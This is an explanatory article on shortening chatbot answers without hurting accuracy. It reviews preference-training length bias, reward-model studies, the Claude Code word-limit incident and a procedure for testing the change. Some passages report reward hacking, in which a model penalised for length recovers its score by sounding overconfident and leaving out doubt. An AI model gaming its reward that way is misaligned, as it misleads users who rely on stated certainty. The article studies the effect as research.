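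Even a higher return rate doesn't prove that users are better off. The New York Times reports that researchers from OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and studied 981 people who used it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. So a company testing shorter answers should also ask a sample of users whether they finished what they came to do, and check whether the answers they relied on were correct.

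## Making a capable model brief without losing accuracy

Much of a chatbot's wordiness comes from preference training, which teaches the model to produce answers that people tend to choose. A developer who wants shorter answers can change this training, add an instruction to the prompt, offer users a setting or hide some of the text. Any of these can make answers less accurate or harder to check, depending largely on which text users no longer see.

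### How preference training lengthens answers

The training usually has two stages. First, people choose between pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to score the chosen answer higher. Then the chatbot writes many answers to practice prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues examined how much length matters at each stage. They trained a small Llama model on three sets of preferences: human choices between answers to general questions, upvotes on technical answers, and artificial preferences between replies in conversations.

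| | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before training | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average answer after training | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

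For the last row, the researchers grouped the answers by length into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. Almost all of the gain on the general questions disappeared in this comparison.

People only slightly favored longer answers to the general questions, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. For most pairs, the model gave the two answers nearly equal scores. When the scores differed widely, the longer answer usually got the higher one, both when the model agreed with people's choices and when it didn't. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flaws in their rewards, notes that people often find complex answers hard to evaluate, which would make it tempting to judge them by length instead of quality.

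The second stage can turn a slight preference for one answer into a near-certainty. As in the length-penalty experiment, once training has converged, the log-odds of the model writing that answer instead of another rise by the difference in their reward scores divided by β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model's behavior.

Suppose the original model is equally likely to write a long or a short answer, and people choose the long one 55.7% of the time. A reward model that matched those choices would score the long answer higher by ln(0.557 / 0.443) = 0.23. With the β of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues normally used, the log-odds rise by 0.23 / 0.04 = 5.7, and the trained chatbot writes the long answer 99.7% of the time, compared with 87% for a β of 0.12. Real training stops before it converges, so the shift is usually smaller.

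Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

LLM judges then compared the trained models with the original one. The models trained on length alone won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, against 58%, 58% and 63% for those trained with the usual reward model. Some of this may be due to the judges' bias toward longer answers. However, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% on the general questions, even though those answers were longer on average (141 tokens against 118). Training for length had therefore also changed the content, perhaps by making the answers more descriptive.

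### What has changed since 2023

Preference training can still lengthen answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard training method doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With a reward that took length into account, the average was 1,178 tokens, while the model's score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8. The answers grew longer early in training and then shrank as the score leveled off.

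Some reward models now have the opposite bias, against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each question had a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a verbose correct answer, with average lengths of 184, 171 and 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should rank each correct answer above the wrong one equally often. An older model did so more often for the verbose answer. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, did so more often for the concise one, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one.

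The researchers reduced both biases without retraining. They found the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separated verbose answers from concise ones, and subtracted it before the model calculated its score. Accuracy on the concise answers didn't fall.

All five reward models also penalized expressions of doubt. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A developer who uses such a model to train a chatbot to be direct could also train it to leave out doubts that users need to know about.

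### Rewards that fit the length to the question

Removing length from the reward altogether creates a different problem, because some questions need long answers. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, trained a reward model that calculates

score = quality + w × length score,

where w depends on the question. A request to explain something as if to a five-year-old should get a high w, and a question about what makes garlic spicy a low one. The training pushes the quality score to be unrelated to length, so that length counts only through the second term.

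The team compared this adaptive model with an ordinary reward model and two other corrections. One balanced the training data so that long and short answers won equally often, and the other removed length from the score.

| Reward model | Agreement with people's choices | Errors on "length-neutral" pairs | Errors on "length-sensitive" pairs | Chatbot's average answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
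| Ordinary | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% | 261 tokens |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% | 125 tokens |
| Length removed | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% | 206 tokens |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% | 228 tokens |

The two uniform corrections made fewer errors than the ordinary reward model where length shouldn't matter, but more than twice as many where people wanted detail. The adaptive model's error rates fell between theirs and the ordinary model's in both cases, and it agreed with people slightly more often overall. With GPT-4o as the judge, the chatbot trained on the adaptive model beat the one trained on the ordinary model in 37% of comparisons and lost in 28%, with answers about 13% shorter.

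These gains are modest, and GPT-4o may have its own length bias. Bu and colleagues also sorted the test pairs by the relative length of the chosen and rejected answers, so a pair could count as length-sensitive just because the longer answer was better. The method doesn't adapt to the individual user, though developers can still accommodate a user's taste by steering the model. It adapts only to the question.

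### What can go wrong with a length penalty

A simpler method is to subtract points for every token, but the model may then find another way to raise its score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B, another small model, with the reward

reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100.

The researchers repeated the training four times with each of three weights for the length penalty (λ = 0, 4 and 8). The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also became overconfident and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty (λ = 0), the same training did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused both effects.

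The researchers' explanation is that flawed reward models favor several surface features at once. When length is penalized, the chatbot can recover some of the lost score by sounding confident. This is bad for users because they rely heavily on stated certainty when deciding whether to believe an answer.

Accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark didn't change, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases in preference training and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere. Their own experiment used a very small model, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in a commercial one.

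### Four ways to shorten what users read

| Method | What changes | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's habits in every product that uses it | Side effects on confidence and accuracy; slow to reverse |
| Prompt instruction | Answers in one product | The model may leave out working, conditions or corrections; the effect varies between models |
| User setting | Answers for people who choose it | One length for every question; many users never open the settings |
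| Hiding the reasoning | Only what the user sees | The wait and cost remain; readers can't check the working |

Training is suited to changing a general habit, such as opening with a compliment. A prompt instruction is much easier to try and to withdraw than training. A user setting can apply the same kind of instruction only to people who asked for it, so fewer people are affected if accuracy drops.

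Hiding the reasoning is the least likely of the four methods to change the answer, because the model still writes all of it. But readers can't notice when the hidden reasoning is inconsistent with the conclusion. During a long job, an agent that shows nothing may also seem to have stopped.

Shortening a model's replies is a separate decision from reducing its reasoning. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises developers to change the length of replies through the prompt, because the effort setting barely affects it. A developer who lowers the effort to get shorter replies would therefore lose some capability without shortening them much. Anthropic also found that at medium effort or above, the model still reasoned first even when told to skip its deliberation.

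### The Claude Code word limit

In April 2026, a prompt instruction to be brief made Claude Code worse at programming. Claude Opus 4.7, which was about to launch, tended to be verbose. Anthropic says the verbosity made the model smarter on hard problems but used more tokens. The company told it to write at most 25 words between tool calls (the steps in which an agent runs a command or edits a file) and to keep final responses within 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

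Anthropic released the instruction on April 16, after several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. While investigating complaints about quality, its engineers later removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

The text between steps may help because a model generates each new word based on the text before it, including its own earlier notes. Suppose an agent writes this while fixing a bug: "The test fails because the server stores dates in UTC and the page shows local time. I'll convert them on the page and leave the database alone, because the billing job also reads it." To fit this 34-word note into a 25-word limit, the agent would probably drop the part about billing. Twenty steps later, it might change the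 database and break the billing job.

The bug that made Claude Code forgetful that spring supports this explanation, because the agent gradually lost its record of why it had made its choices. The bug removed hidden reasoning rather than visible notes, but the model can use either as a record.

Anthropic doesn't report separate results for the two limits. The limit on notes is the more likely cause of the harm, since the agent writes its final response after finishing the code. But in a long session, the final response to one request is also part of the context for the next. Anthropic says the harm came from the instruction combined with other prompt changes, so the same limits might do less damage in another product.

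### A study in which brevity raised accuracy

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports that telling large models to be brief raised their accuracy by 26.3 percentage points, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result. Hakim first ran 31 open and commercial models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of them. Hakim then tested seven models on only those 115 problems, using three kinds of prompt.

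| Prompt | Four large models | Three small models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.2% | 84.4% |
| Brief | 66.5% | 81.3% |
| Answer only | 61.7% | 69.5% |

The 26.3 points therefore apply to the 7.7% of problems that Hakim selected because large models did badly on them. Hakim also picked the four large models partly because they tended to overthink, and calls the narrowing of the gap between large and small models an upper bound.

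This selection exaggerates the benefit. If a model fails a question under one wording but would often pass it under others, almost any new wording will look like an improvement. The selection had the opposite effect on the small models' results, because Hakim chose questions they had mostly answered correctly. A reworded prompt that didn't mention length would have shown how much of the gain came from brevity.

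The prompts differed in format as well as length. On the multiple-choice tests, the standard prompt was just the question followed by "Answer:", while the brief prompt asked for the letter and one sentence of explanation. The grading program looked for a letter and marked the response wrong if it found no clear answer. Some of the gain could therefore come from large models answering in a form the program recognized, although Hakim checked 200 responses and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly.

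The results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fit this explanation. Its standard prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", while the brief prompt asked for an answer and a reason in ten words or less. BoolQ was the only benchmark on which the gap between small and large models didn't shrink. Hakim argues that elaboration helps on these questions because they require the model to combine several sentences.

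Even if brevity caused the whole gain, the effect on a complete benchmark could be small. A rise of 26.3 points on 115 problems adds 2.0 points to the score across all 1,485. Hakim didn't test the brief prompt on the other 1,370, and a drop of 2.2 points there would cancel the gain. The most striking result, in which large models overtook small ones in mathematics and science, is based on 13 and 11 problems respectively.

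The study still gives some reason to think that long reasoning can introduce errors on easy questions. Hakim read 100 failed responses from large models and classed 41% to 82% of them, depending on the benchmark, as long but faulty reasoning. Removing the reasoning altogether was worse than shortening it, with a loss of about 5 points for the large models and 12 for the small ones.

### Short answers to questions with a false premise

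Instructions to be brief hurt accuracy more in tests by Giskard, a company that evaluates AI systems. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) took false stories from satirical websites and asked 17 models about them as if they were true. One question was which country planned to send elite units to secure French institutions if a certain party won an election. In the example given, a model named Italy and described a secret agreement between the two governments. A model passed if it rejected the premise, said it knew of no such event or otherwise avoided presenting the satire as fact.

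The test had 876 items in English, French and Spanish. In 446 of them, the system prompt asked for a short answer, with wording such as "in a concise manner" or "in a few words". The other 430 had no such instruction. Asking for short answers significantly lowered scores, by up to 20%, for 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Six models showed no significant change, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

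*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) suggests that a rebuttal needs room to identify the false premise, explain the error and give the right information. But a six-word rebuttal, "I know of no such plan", would have passed. The instruction's wording may be part of the problem, since "in a few words" implies that the question has a simple answer. A developer could test this by also telling the model to correct any false assumption first.

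Most users rarely ask about satirical news, so the overall loss in an ordinary product would be much smaller than 20%. The same weakness could matter more with medical myths or mistaken beliefs about the law. Le Jeune and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which might check the premise in hidden text before writing a short reply. Three LLM judges scored the answers by majority vote.

### Why the three results differ

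The studies shortened different kinds of text on different tasks.

| | Task | Text that became shorter | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Programming in many steps | Notes between steps and the final message | 3% lower on one evaluation |
| Hakim | Selected short problems | Working and answer together | 26.3 points higher for large models |
| Phare | Questions based on satire | The whole answer, including any correction | Up to 20% lower |

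A programming agent has to keep track of many decisions, so its notes can be useful long after it writes them. A short science question needs much less reasoning, and extra steps give the model more chances to make a mistake. When a question has a false premise, the correction is the most important part of the answer, and leaving it out makes the answer wrong.

Cutting a summary or an offer of further help after a correct answer can't make that answer wrong. Cutting text before the answer is riskier when the model does its working there. Hidden reasoning should reduce this risk in a chatbot, because the model can do the working before the visible reply. It doesn't remove the risk for agents, since the Claude models in Claude Code also reasoned in hidden text and still did worse with the word limit.

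These findings support removing preamble, repetition and closing offers first. They give less support to a fixed word limit, which doesn't specify what to remove.

### GPT-5.5 Instant

A newer model can give shorter and more accurate answers than the one it replaces. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) introduced a new default model for ChatGPT in May, with answers the company describes as tighter and more to the point. In OpenAI's evaluations, the new model made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. On difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it made 37.3% fewer.

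The length figure comes from press coverage. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT’s New Default Model* (2026) reports 30.2% fewer words and 29.2% fewer lines. Tom's Guide's *I tested GPT-5.5 Instant* cites OpenAI for a reduction of roughly 30%, but only "in certain scenarios", so the reduction may not apply to the high-stakes prompts.

Shorter answers can contain fewer false claims because they make fewer claims overall. If both figures applied to the same answers, the new model would write 69.8% as many words and make 47.5% as many false claims. False claims per word would then fall by about 32%, and the rest of the improvement would come from writing less. Readers would still benefit from that part of the improvement, provided the missing text contained nothing they needed.

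The comparison doesn't show that brevity made the model more accurate, because OpenAI changed the whole model. eWeek also reports that the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 65.4 to 81.2, which shorter answers alone probably wouldn't explain. To isolate the effect of length, OpenAI would have to compare long and short answers from the same model.

One of OpenAI's examples shows the risk of stopping too soon. A user asks GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant to check a piece of algebra that contains a mistake, and both first reply that it is correct. GPT-5.5 Instant then tests the solution, finds that it fails, locates the error and gives the right answer. GPT-5.3 Instant also finds that the solution fails but wrongly answers that the equation has no real solution. A shorter answer from the newer model that ended after the first line would have told the user that the faulty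 algebra was correct.

### Testing a brevity change before release

The following procedure tests whether a new prompt instruction or a retrained model makes the answers worse, not whether users like the change.

1. Name the text that should go, such as restated questions, repeated summaries and offers of further help. Tell the model to keep necessary conditions, warnings and corrections. For an agent, hide or collapse the notes between steps before limiting them.

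2. Choose the tasks without looking at how well the current version does on them. Include quick facts, explanations, questions with a false premise, questions with an uncertain answer and jobs with many steps. Most should be open-ended, because multiple-choice scores can miss a loss of accuracy.

3. Run the current version, the brief version and a third version with a reworded prompt that doesn't mention length. The third shows how much scores move after any change of wording. Give all three the same instructions on answer format and enough tokens to finish. Repeat this for every model that will use the prompt. If the change is to a reward model, train chatbots from at least two starting models and test the answers they write, since scores on a fixed set of answers can't reveal a bias that has moved elsewhere.

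4. Score correctness, missing conditions and uncorrected false premises separately. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) alongside correctness. Record the hidden tokens and the waiting time too, in case the model has only moved its text out of sight.

5. Compare the old and new versions task by task. The number of tasks needed is roughly

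   n = 8 × c / d²,

   where c is the share of tasks that only one version gets right and d is the smallest drop worth detecting. If c is 10% and d is 3 percentage points, n = 8 × 0.10 / 0.03² = 889. With 300 tasks, the margin of error would be about 3.6 points, so a drop like the one in Claude Code could easily go unnoticed.

6. Set the largest acceptable loss before seeing the results. Suppose the limit is 3 points, and in 1,000 tasks only the old version is right on 58 and only the new one on 42. The estimated loss is 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 3.6 to a gain of 0.4. The brief version fails the test, because the loss could be more than 3 points. Apply a stricter limit to tasks where mistakes are costly, and report them separately so that easy questions can't hide a loss.

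7. If the brief version fails, remove its instructions one at a time and test again. For the Claude Code prompt, this would mean testing the limit on notes and the limit on final responses separately.

8. Release the change to a small random share of users and keep the old version ready. Leave it there long enough for long sessions and rare problems to appear. Anthropic has adopted such waiting periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce intelligence, and plans to have more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public. Watch for failed tasks, corrections from users and requests for information that the longer answers used to include.
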